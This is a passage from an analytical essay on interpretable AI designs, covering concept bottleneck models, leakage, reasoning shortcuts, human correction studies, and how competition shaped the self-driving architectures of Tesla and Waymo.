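where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. It predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Perplexity was therefore about 12% higher than predicted. A plain power law predicted 2.25, so the formula did much better, and the forecast is impressive over such a distance.

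A good forecast of the concept model's performance doesn't show how an ordinary model would have performed. Showing that would require training a model of the same size and design, without the module, on the same 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models.

The fitted curves can't replace the twin because their estimate of the loss floor is too uncertain. The fitted floor for ordinary diffusion models is 2.658, so even with unlimited compute, such a model would beat Steerling-8B's loss by at most 0.06. At the lower end of the floor's interval, 1.950, the possible gap is more than ten times as large.

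The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The first score averages seven benchmarks before instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), and the second averages six benchmarks, some of them different, after instruction tuning. According to Madsen and colleagues, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
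|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which roughly matches the paper's summary. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Without that benchmark, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training, when it was trained on a further 150 billion tokens that included extra maths and code. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of the other five models.

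LLaDA is probably the most relevant comparison, since it is an ordinary diffusion model of the same size. It scores 10 points higher before instruction tuning, but the constraint can't explain the whole gap, because LLaDA used more computation and Madsen and colleagues describe mistakes in their own training. They gradually hid more of the text during pretraining, which left the model too little context to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training recovered much of that loss. These comparisons therefore can't show whether the concept module lowers scores by a small amount or a fairly large one.

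### Whether larger models use concepts better

Guide Labs also claims that its models become easier to interpret as they grow, which addresses a reasonable worry that a larger network would have more capacity to bypass the concepts. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures improve with computation in both concept families. Larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and keep the known and unknown parts more separate. More training text mainly improves alignment, which is how well the words a concept makes likely match its label. Concept contribution also rises. With a fixed budget, developers must choose between a larger model and more text, so they can't maximise every measure at once.

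Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is less informative about detection than it looks, because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If ten concepts apply to a chunk, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027. The AUC of 96.2% for known concepts, reported in the company's February release, is better evidence. It means that if one passage contains a concept and another doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score about 96% of the time.

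The forecasts are also less consistent than the company suggests. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B separated known and unknown parts better than predicted, scoring 1.55 against a forecast of 2.16 (lower is better). That forecast is based on total computation alone. The company's more detailed formula, which treats model size and training text separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, so by that standard the result was much worse than expected.

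The two formulas also give different results for the residual. In the formula that uses only computation, the diffusion models' concept contribution approaches 1, so the residual's share would eventually vanish. In the one that separates model size and text, the concept contribution levels off at about 0.86. If the second fit is right, the residual will keep a share of the output however large the model becomes.

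Some problems appeared only at full scale. In the last third of pretraining, the known and unknown parts became entangled, which Madsen and colleagues hadn't seen in their smaller tests. The model also responded poorly to steering, which means adding a concept's direction during generation to make the text express that concept. About a third of concepts never activated, however strong the steering was.

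Adding training for steering during mid-training raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 and the score for text quality from 0.97 to 1.06, both on scales from 0 to 2. When the concept was described in the prompt instead, the earlier version scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Steering can therefore make the model express a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text is noticeably worse.

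Mid-training also reduced the entanglement, from 1.91 to 1.55. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86, although concept contribution and alignment improved slightly, and Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why. The scaling fits come from models without instruction tuning, so they can't predict how cleanly the concepts will separate in the instruction-tuned version that people talk to.

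## Whether constrained models can really be assessed

Even a small loss of accuracy isn't worth accepting if the constraint reveals little about the model. The ten values on the radiologist's screen are useful only if each one represents what its label describes and carries no other information. Even then, they might not improve her decisions.

### Leakage

In the example with red and blue circles and squares, the only named concept is "is a circle", which limits a strict bottleneck to 50% accuracy. But most concept predictors output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose training produces these scores:

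| Image | Score for "is a circle" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.9 | Present |
| Blue circle | 0.6 | Present |
| Blue square | 0.4 | Absent |
| Red square | 0.1 | Absent |

Every rounded score is correct, so the concept predictor appears perfect. But the task predictor receives the exact scores and can distinguish 0.9 from 0.6. That difference encodes the second bit, the colour, so the model can label every image correctly using one concept that has nothing to do with colour. Information in a concept's value that goes beyond the concept's meaning is called leakage.

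Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose the model wrongly gives a blue circle a circle score of 0.4 and labels it a blue square. A user corrects the score to 1. In training, the scores closest to 1 belonged to red circles, so the model now outputs "red circle", which has the right shape but the wrong colour.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts for predicting whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so a model that used only their meanings would have been right half the time, but the actual model was right 69% of the time.

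They finished training the concept predictor before using the odd and even labels, so those labels couldn't have shaped the scores. Their explanation is that a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so it describes the image's general appearance.

In another test, a label was true when at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the concept model had only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The concept model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained information about the third concept. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if a score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor can't conclude that increased tremors themselves predict it.

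### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its value for the concept "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male. The paper's leakage score compares how well the learned concept values and the true values predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label.

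Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a measure that works on each concept separately. With $\hat{c}_i$ for the predicted value of concept $i$, $c_i$ for its true value and $H(y)$ for the total information in the label $y$, the leakage is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

For the circles and squares, the label contains two bits. The exact score gives both and the true concept gives one, so the leakage is $(2-1)/2$, or 0.5. A companion measure applies the same calculation to information about other concepts.

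Parisini and colleagues show why such a measure is needed with two models that classified computer-generated images of shapes. Both scored 100.0% on the concepts and on the labels. They differed only in the weight $\lambda$ that training placed on the concepts, which was ten times lower in one model. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, label accuracy stayed at 100% in the model with the higher weight but fell to about 33% in the other. That model's rounded concept values were already correct, so replacing them mostly removed leaked information.

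Across eight datasets, the leakage measure correlated with the accuracy that models lost in this kind of test. The correlation ranged from 0.49, for images of skin lesions, to 0.84, so the measure is more useful as a warning than as a precise forecast. Measures of this type also depend on how researchers estimate information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their measure was more stable with some classifiers than others.

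Parisini and colleagues also found that removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum as the task predictor when the task needed a more complex rule increased it in seven of nine. The second result is a problem for designers, who choose weighted sums because people can read them. When the rule is too simple, training tends to encode the missing complexity in the concept values, which makes the rule's inputs harder to interpret.

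### The case for tolerating leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* accepts that leakage is widespread but argues that it is not always harmful, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts often needs it to be accurate. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts omit and sits in a part of the value that corrections leave unchanged.

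For example, a model could represent a red circle with two numbers, one for the shape and one for the colour. A user could then correct the shape without changing the colour. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 fail this condition because a single number holds both facts.

The paper's main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. Its training included a loss that penalizes wrong labels after corrections, and Marcou and colleagues later adapted this loss. The classifier identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

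To check whether the concepts still mattered, the paper compares each species' five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, so 4.3 is about as high as could be expected. Without the extra loss, the overlap fell to 2.0.

The overlap is good evidence that the concepts kept their role, but it doesn't show how often the unnamed values determine the label, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

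The paper answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems right for a radiologist who mainly wants to correct values, but less convincing for an auditor who has to forecast what the model will do. Missing concepts can make a leak-free model wrong, but its output still follows entirely from the concepts it has. The paper also leaves aside the concern that leaked information may rely on misleading patterns in the training data, because all neural networks share that problem. An auditor would still have to look for those patterns.

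### What rounding fixes

The obvious remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no before the task predictor receives it. In the example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, which removes the information about colour and returns accuracy to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on datasets where the concepts contained no information about the label. Models that used exact scores were highly accurate, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to impose the bottleneck that the models are named for.

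Rounding alone doesn't fully prevent leakage. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of image, whatever the values are called. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. A stricter design also uses Koh and colleagues' independent training, so the task predictor can't learn to exploit a hidden code in the concept predictor's outputs. Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures were close to zero for models built this way.

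A constrained model loses accuracy whenever its list of concepts is incomplete. In Marcou and colleagues' tests, the loss was 24 points with nine animal concepts. Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty, because a 51% chance of a bone spur and a 99% chance both become "present".

Some of the small accuracy gaps reported for bottlenecks therefore need rechecking. Koh and colleagues, for example, measured their 2.4-point gap on birds with a jointly trained model, and joint training allows leakage. Defenders of bottlenecks can't answer the bitter lesson objection by combining the accuracy of a leaky model with the assessability of a rounded one.

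### Right answers through wrong concepts

Rounding a concept's value to yes or no can't help if the value means something other than its label. A system that reaches right answers through such mislabelled concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut. This is mainly a risk for systems that combine a neural network with logical rules and learn the concepts only from the final answers.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem through the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network takes the road scene as input and outputs a yes-or-no value for each concept, and a fixed rule turns the two values into a decision. The only feedback during training is whether the decision was right. The table shows the values that three possible networks output for "pedestrian" and "red light", in that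 order.

| Scene | Right decision | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both | Stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

All three networks make the right decision every time, but when the car stops for a pedestrian, the swapped and merged networks both give a red light as the reason. The harm is more serious if someone reuses the concepts in a new rule. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, a car using either faulty network would drive at a pedestrian who is crossing where there is no red light.

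To state the condition generally, let $c$ be the true concept values in a scene, $\alpha(c)$ the values that the network outputs and $\beta$ the rule. A shortcut is possible when the network can learn some incorrect $\alpha$ for which

$$\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta(c)$$

in every scene that appears in training. In the driving example, the network must output (0, 0) when the road is clear. For each of the other three scenes, any of the three outputs that contain a 1 will stop the car. That gives $3\times3\times3=27$ error-free networks, of which only one has the right concepts. If the training data never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the output for that scene is unrestricted, and the number of faulty networks rises from 26 to 35.

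More images of the same scenes can't help, because all 27 networks already make no mistakes on them. So scale doesn't remove this problem unless it also brings new kinds of scene or a different training signal. Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the loss, the coverage of the training data and the range of functions the network can learn, and sort the known remedies by cause. The next table shows several of these remedies applied to the driving example with all four scenes in the training data.

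| Remedy | Extra labels | Faulty networks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26 |
| Label both concepts | Two per image | 0 |
| Label pedestrians only | One per image | 3 |
| Train on emergencies too | The right action in each new scene | 3 |
| Require that the values suffice to reconstruct the scene | None | 5 |
| Use a separate network for each concept, which sees only the relevant object | None, but something must first separate the objects | 0 |

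The emergency remedy assumes that the car can recognise an emergency and that, during one, it must stop only for pedestrians. The remedy works because the decision to stop then depends only on pedestrians. Reconstruction rules out the merged network because that network gives three different scenes the same values, but it doesn't rule out the swapped network, which gives each scene different values.

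Another approach is to train several networks and compare their concepts. If they all stop the car but disagree about whether there is a red light, users know not to trust that explanation. The comparison needs no extra labels, but it doesn't show which network is right.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't require significant annotation. A bottleneck like the knee model uses annotated concepts from the start of training, but annotation is much harder to provide when a system needs thousands of concepts.

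### Whether corrections help

Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections improved grades on the knee task, but the corrections used flawless values and a good list of concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) relaxed both assumptions. They generated pictures of fictional robots that belong to one of two types, depending on features such as foot shape. Because they wrote the rule that assigns the types, they knew exactly which concepts mattered.

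An end-to-end network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary concept bottlenecks with different lists of concepts. The simulated expert is right about each concept 80% of the time, and the last column uses the dataset's own concept labels.

| Concepts | No corrections | Expert corrects up to one | Expert corrects all uncertain ones | Dataset labels replace all uncertain ones |
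|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Those visible in a limited sample | 77.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
| The same, with automated labels | 71.9 | 57.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 64.1 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck scored four points higher than the end-to-end network. With corrections from the simulated expert, it only matched the network. The expert did better by correcting one value than by correcting them all, because an expert who is wrong 20% of the time also replaces correct values with wrong ones.

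The limited sample left out four of the ten foot shapes. The bottleneck correctly classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. Even with every listed concept correct, it stayed two points behind the end-to-end network, because correcting concepts cannot add one that isn't on the list.

Correcting automated concepts greatly reduced the models' accuracy. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the models' concept values with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding changes a 0.6 to a 1 but leaves every yes-or-no answer the same. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the corrections, so the models had been relying on leakage, the extra information in the unrounded values. These tests used Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free bottleneck, and the researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. Anyone with access to a model can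 run this check without concept annotations.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a language model as the corrector. Like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the concepts, but it achieved only 11% of the possible improvement, compared with the expert's 42%. Most of its mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its corrections will help.

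Constrained models did much better in a test on checking completed Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts was whether a particular row, column or block was valid. The models could pass boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided themselves. The end-to-end network could decide only 2.6% of the boards at that accuracy, while the ordinary bottleneck decided 79.8%. The task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because people know the complete rule and there were only 1,000 boards.

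Even here, small errors add up. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards contain at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, 56% of boards do. When the researchers made the images blurrier, the share of boards that the bottleneck could decide fell to 58.8%.

### Tests with people

Simulated experts don't get tired or trust a machine too much. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews studies with real users. These studies suggest that people find concept explanations easy to interpret, and that the explanations help them predict a model's outputs and, to some extent, judge them critically.

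There is less evidence that people make better decisions. In one experiment covered by the review, people did better on two game-like tasks after seeing concept explanations. But they worked without help both before and after seeing them, so the experiment tested the explanations as teaching material. In another, lay users who could edit the concepts made better decisions together with the model, particularly when the model was fairly inaccurate. That experiment had no comparison groups that worked alone, saw only the model's label, or saw the concepts but couldn't edit them. So the improvement could have come from the label, the concepts or the editing.

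*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared people who could edit concepts with people who couldn't. The experts who couldn't edit them agreed with the model in 81% of cases, although it was right in only 70%. So they must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 11% of cases, more than a third of the model's mistakes. Seeing the concepts wasn't enough for these experts to reliably notice when the model was wrong.

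The experts who could edit the concepts agreed with the model's first answer in 66% of cases and were more accurate overall. Their agreement rose by almost 13 points after they made corrections. The paper interprets this as better-justified trust, but we should expect some increase because a corrected output partly reflects the expert's own opinion.

Lay people also agreed with the model much more after editing its concepts, and the paper warns that they could come to trust it too much. It suggests that experts treated the model as a second opinion, while lay people may have followed it when they were unsure. Even showing lay people the concepts without letting them edit any increased both their agreement with the model and their accuracy.

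### Explaining a model after training

The main alternative is to train an end-to-end model and explain it afterwards, which loses no accuracy and works on existing models. Madsen and colleagues object that these methods can mislead. For example, a probe trained on a network's internal values can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The criticism is fair, but a leaky bottleneck can mislead people in much the same way. Post-training methods have also improved. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Arad and colleagues, who found that patterns from sparse autoencoders work well for steering language models if people select the right ones. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, an ordinary network became correctable without a loss term for predicting concepts, although its training did penalise wrong labels after corrections.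 The units chosen for correction matched their concepts with an AUC of 81%, compared with about 94% for the model trained directly on the concepts. A strict bottleneck with rounded values still guarantees that no other information can reach the output, whereas people searching a finished network can always miss something. A leaky bottleneck loses that guarantee, and only tests on the particular model can show whether it is easier to assess than an end-to-end model with a good explanation.

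## Whether competition removes constraints from deployed products

A constraint that makes a model easier to assess is useful only if companies keep it in the products they sell. Competitive erosion is the gradual loosening or removal of a constraint because competing products without it sell or perform better. It could happen even if constraints reduce performance only slightly in the laboratory, since a small disadvantage can lose a sale.

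### How erosion would work

Imagine a company that sells the knee x-ray model with a strict bottleneck of ten clinical concepts. Erosion would go roughly like this.

1. Hospitals compare products by accuracy, speed and price, which they can check before buying. Finding out whether the ten values really determine the grade takes extra experiments, such as giving the model the wrong concepts, and a buyer has to know to ask for them.
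2. The constraint makes the product look worse on some of these measures. The list of concepts may leave out something useful, and the company has to pay radiologists to annotate its training images.
3. A rival's end-to-end model starts to win sales. The company's engineers add a side channel, which recovers the missing accuracy without changing the ten values on the screen.
4. The company repeats its accuracy test and the score goes up. Nothing in the test measures how much the grade still depends on the concepts.
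5. Once the side channel decides most grades, the concept layer adds little except cost, and a later version can drop it.

In the knee results of Zabounidis and colleagues, a plain side channel added three points of ordinary accuracy, but the model fell 18 points behind the strict bottleneck once someone corrected every concept. A company or hospital that tested only ordinary accuracy would not see this loss.

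Competition could remove a constraint without anyone deciding that assessability doesn't matter, but only if buyers can't see how assessable a product is and can see the constraint's drawbacks. Proof checkers avoid this pressure because mathematicians want the certificate itself. Gates on AI agents are more vulnerable because users notice every task a gate blocks but rarely learn about the attacks it prevents.

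A deployed product may remove the constraint, bypass it, or keep it, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether competition was the cause. A company without rivals would also drop a module that made its cars drive badly, so evidence that competition erodes constraints has to include some sign that rivals influenced the decision.

### Turning a performance penalty into a delay

How much pressure a penalty creates depends partly on how long it keeps a company behind its rivals. The scaling results for language models allow a rough calculation. For ordinary autoregressive models, Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve in which loss falls as computation to the power −0.060. If a constraint raises the loss by a fraction $p$ at any given amount of computation, the constrained model needs

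$$\frac{C'}{C} = (1+p)^{1/0.060}$$

times as much computation to match its rival. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group updated in November, puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. If the company's own computation grows at that rate, it catches up with the rival's present loss after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C'/C)}{\ln 5} \text{ years}.$$

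| Increase in loss | Computation needed to match the rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 times | 5 weeks |
| 2% | 1.39 times | 11 weeks |
| 5% | 2.25 times | 6 months |
| 10% | 4.90 times | 12 months |

Because the exponent is small, a 1% penalty delays a company by weeks and a 5% penalty delays it by half a year. The delay stays the same from year to year if the percentage does, so a company with a 5% penalty remains six months behind.

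The company could avoid the delay by spending more on each training run. With a 5% penalty, it would have to pay for 2.25 times the computation. In the same fits, the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.528, so the company's model would also be about 54% larger than the rival's. It would cost more to run for every customer and would probably respond more slowly. With a 1% penalty, the model would be only 9% larger.

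#### What the calculation assumes

The delay depends only moderately on how fast computation grows. Epoch AI has given a 90% interval of four to six times a year, which puts the delay for a 5% penalty between 5.4 and 7 months. The calculation ignores better training methods, which also lower the loss. If they had the same effect as another tripling of computation each year, the delay would fall from six months to less than four.

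The exponent is a bigger source of doubt. It comes from small models, and the formula lets the loss fall toward zero, although Madsen and colleagues also estimate a minimum loss that no amount of computation would remove. As models approach such a minimum, extra computation reduces the loss more slowly. If the effective exponent at the frontier were −0.030, both delays would double, to about 11 weeks and a year.

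The calculation also requires a value for $p$, and nobody has measured one for a large constrained language model. Steerling-8B has no unconstrained counterpart of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with. The table therefore converts an assumed penalty into time, and doesn't show which row applies to a real product.

#### How fast the lead changes

Epoch AI has also measured how long language models stay at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

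If a company would otherwise have held the lead for seven weeks, a five-week delay would cut that to two. A six-month delay is longer than three typical leads combined, so the company would probably never take the lead. By this estimate, a company competing at the frontier might be able to absorb a 1% penalty, but a 5% penalty would severely damage its position.

The comparison is loose because a lower loss doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The new leader can come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook the company's o1-mini. The leading company therefore changes less often than every seven weeks.

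Most products don't need the best model. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month delay means a score roughly seven points lower. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. A customer who was satisfied with the older model might accept the delay in exchange for a product she could check, if she had a way to tell that it was checkable.

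### Tesla's move to one network

Self-driving cars offer a longer record than language models, since companies have built them with explicit internal interfaces for well over a decade. Early designs split the work into modules. Perception found the objects around the car, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose a path.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published in December 2025, describes the interface between perception, prediction and planning modules. A programmer decided what the software should record about each object, such as the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. This is an information-flow constraint much like a concept bottleneck. After a collision with a cyclist, an engineer could check whether perception had failed to detect her, prediction had produced the wrong path,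 or planning had failed to use a correct prediction. But if the programmer hadn't included a field for where a pedestrian was looking, the planner couldn't use that information.

Tesla used to work this way. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that the company had found it very hard to write human values into code. Tesla replaced the modules with an end-to-end network in version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver assistance software.

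Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports an example from a post by Elluswamy. A car approaches a puddle and could avoid it by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A hand-written planner needs numbers for how bad the splash is and how bad it is to cross the line, plus more numbers for thousands of similar choices. A network that learns from human driving can pick up these judgments without anyone writing them down. During training, corrections flow from the steering and braking outputs back through the network to the camera inputs, so every part of the network adjusts to the final task.

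The problem in this example is more a rule that was too weak than a missing concept. The planner may know about the puddle, the lane and the absence of traffic but still have no good way to weigh them. A network also needs fewer built-in assumptions when it has many examples to learn from, and Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

Elluswamy says that most rivals use modular, sensor-heavy systems, but he doesn't cite competitive pressure as a reason for Tesla's approach. By his account, Tesla gave up a more easily inspected design because that design drove worse. This supports the bitter lesson objection more directly than it supports the claim that competition erodes constraints, although a company that wants to sell cars is unlikely to describe the decision as a concession to competitors.

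#### Version 15

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15, which it says upgrades every part of the end-to-end network. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elon Musk has said the new model has roughly ten times as many parameters as the previous one, though Tesla hasn't published the numbers. Tesla also now uses a model that learned its fleet's route preferences for navigation at the start and end of a trip, and it plans to extend this to whole routes.

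The change to the on-screen display matters most for assessability. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) explains that the old display drew the cars, lanes and objects that the software had detected. The new one, Tesla Reality View, uses a network to generate a realistic video of the surroundings, seen from a virtual camera above the car. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe this as replacing "all of the explicit model signals" with a single end-to-end visualization that uses less computation.

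A driver can check the objects drawn on the car's screen against the road. If a cyclist is beside the car and the screen shows an empty lane, the driver knows that the software has missed the cyclist. A generated video also shows whether a cyclist is there, but it doesn't show whether the network classified her as a cyclist or took her into account when it chose a path. A convincing video could increase drivers' trust in the system without giving them more information about it.

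The old drawings may not have explained much either. A network can output both a list of objects and a steering command without using the list to steer, just as a model can predict bone spurs and a knee grade in parallel. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces the new view, but the view and the steering may still rely on different information.

The new display may well be better for predicting what the car will do next. Arrows show planned turns and pins show planned parking spots. techAU's reviewer thought the hardest part of supervising the system had always been working out what it was about to do. So the forecasting half of assessability may have improved while explanation got worse.

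#### What Tesla keeps

Tesla can still test the network, though mostly from the outside. Elluswamy describes a tool that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions within milliseconds, and a learned simulator in which engineers can try a new driving model before it reaches the road. Both can expose bad behaviour without requiring the network to make its decisions through variables that people have named.

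Tesla has removed the constraint inside the network but kept constraints around it. The main safeguard in customers' cars is the driver, who has to watch the road at all times. Elluswamy said in October 2026 that the first customer cars might join Tesla's Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. techAU reports that these cars would have to come under Tesla's geofences (limits on where a car may drive) and fleet management before any could run without a driver.

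Buyers see the kind of figures that the erosion mechanism predicts. Tesla's headline claim for version 15 is "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but Tesla hasn't defined a critical case or given the baseline for the comparison. Its October safety report lists one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a ratio of about nine. The ratio falls to about three when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas that have their active safety features on.

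Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers. They measure the software together with a supervising human, so they don't measure how safely the network would drive alone. A buyer also couldn't tell from them whether the system had become easier or harder to assess.

### Waymo's mixture

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, runs a driverless taxi service. It has also moved a long way towards learning, although it often stands for the opposite approach. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company says that the industry's many small modules became impossible to maintain at scale. It now prefers a few large models that let data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors", which is close to Sutton's argument.

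Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the present design, which has three learned parts.

- The sensor fusion encoder combines cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. It reacts quickly and locates objects precisely.
- The driving VLM is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear.
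- The world decoder takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training. Training corrections pass through all three parts, so the system learns end to end even though it is modular. Alongside the embeddings, the model produces structured outputs that people can read, including objects, their attributes and a map of the road. The slides *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) similarly show the encoder passing on both objects and sensor embeddings.

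In the terms used for concept models, Waymo has kept the named variables and added a very large side channel, so the objects no longer limit what information the decoder can use. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained to Understanding AI that driving isn't a task where "you can just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough to drive well. Understanding AI's writer suspects that Waymo represents each object by a learned vector, as in one of its 2024 research papers. Such a vector might include the position of a pedestrian's head and arms even if no one specified that it should.

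#### What the named objects are still for

Waymo says the structured outputs help it check the car's decisions as it drives, run realistic simulations efficiently, and provide clear feedback for training and evaluation. The outputs also help with testing before release, because engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the encoder found them all without having to judge the whole drive.

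All of these uses remain possible with the side channel. An engineer can measure how many pedestrians the encoder misses even if the decoder gets most of its information from embeddings. But she can't conclude that the car braked because of a listed pedestrian. Keeping named variables for testing is therefore a weaker constraint than making the decision depend on them, and it reduces accuracy much less because the network can still use other information.

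Waymo's stricter constraint is now at the output, where a separate onboard layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driving without a human at large scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet its safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

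Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't a simple rule checker like Lean's. Its value depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the system it checks. Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions. But if half of the dangerous proposals happen because the sensors missed an object that the checker also misses, the rate rises to about one in 20,000.

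Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 account also says that the world decoder produces signals for checking paths. The account doesn't say how much the layer relies on those signals, and an outsider would need to know this before putting much trust in the layer's independence.

#### Does the structure make Waymo safer?

Tsui reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities. These figures come from the company, as Tesla's do, but no human was there to correct the car.

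Comparisons between Waymo and Tesla still can't show that named objects or the validation layer made the difference, because the companies also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they drive only where the company has prepared a service. Tesla relies on cameras and sells its software to drivers in around 20 markets. Removing the validation layer from some of Waymo's cars would isolate its effect, but nobody would want to test that on public roads, and Waymo hasn't published a simulated test in either account.

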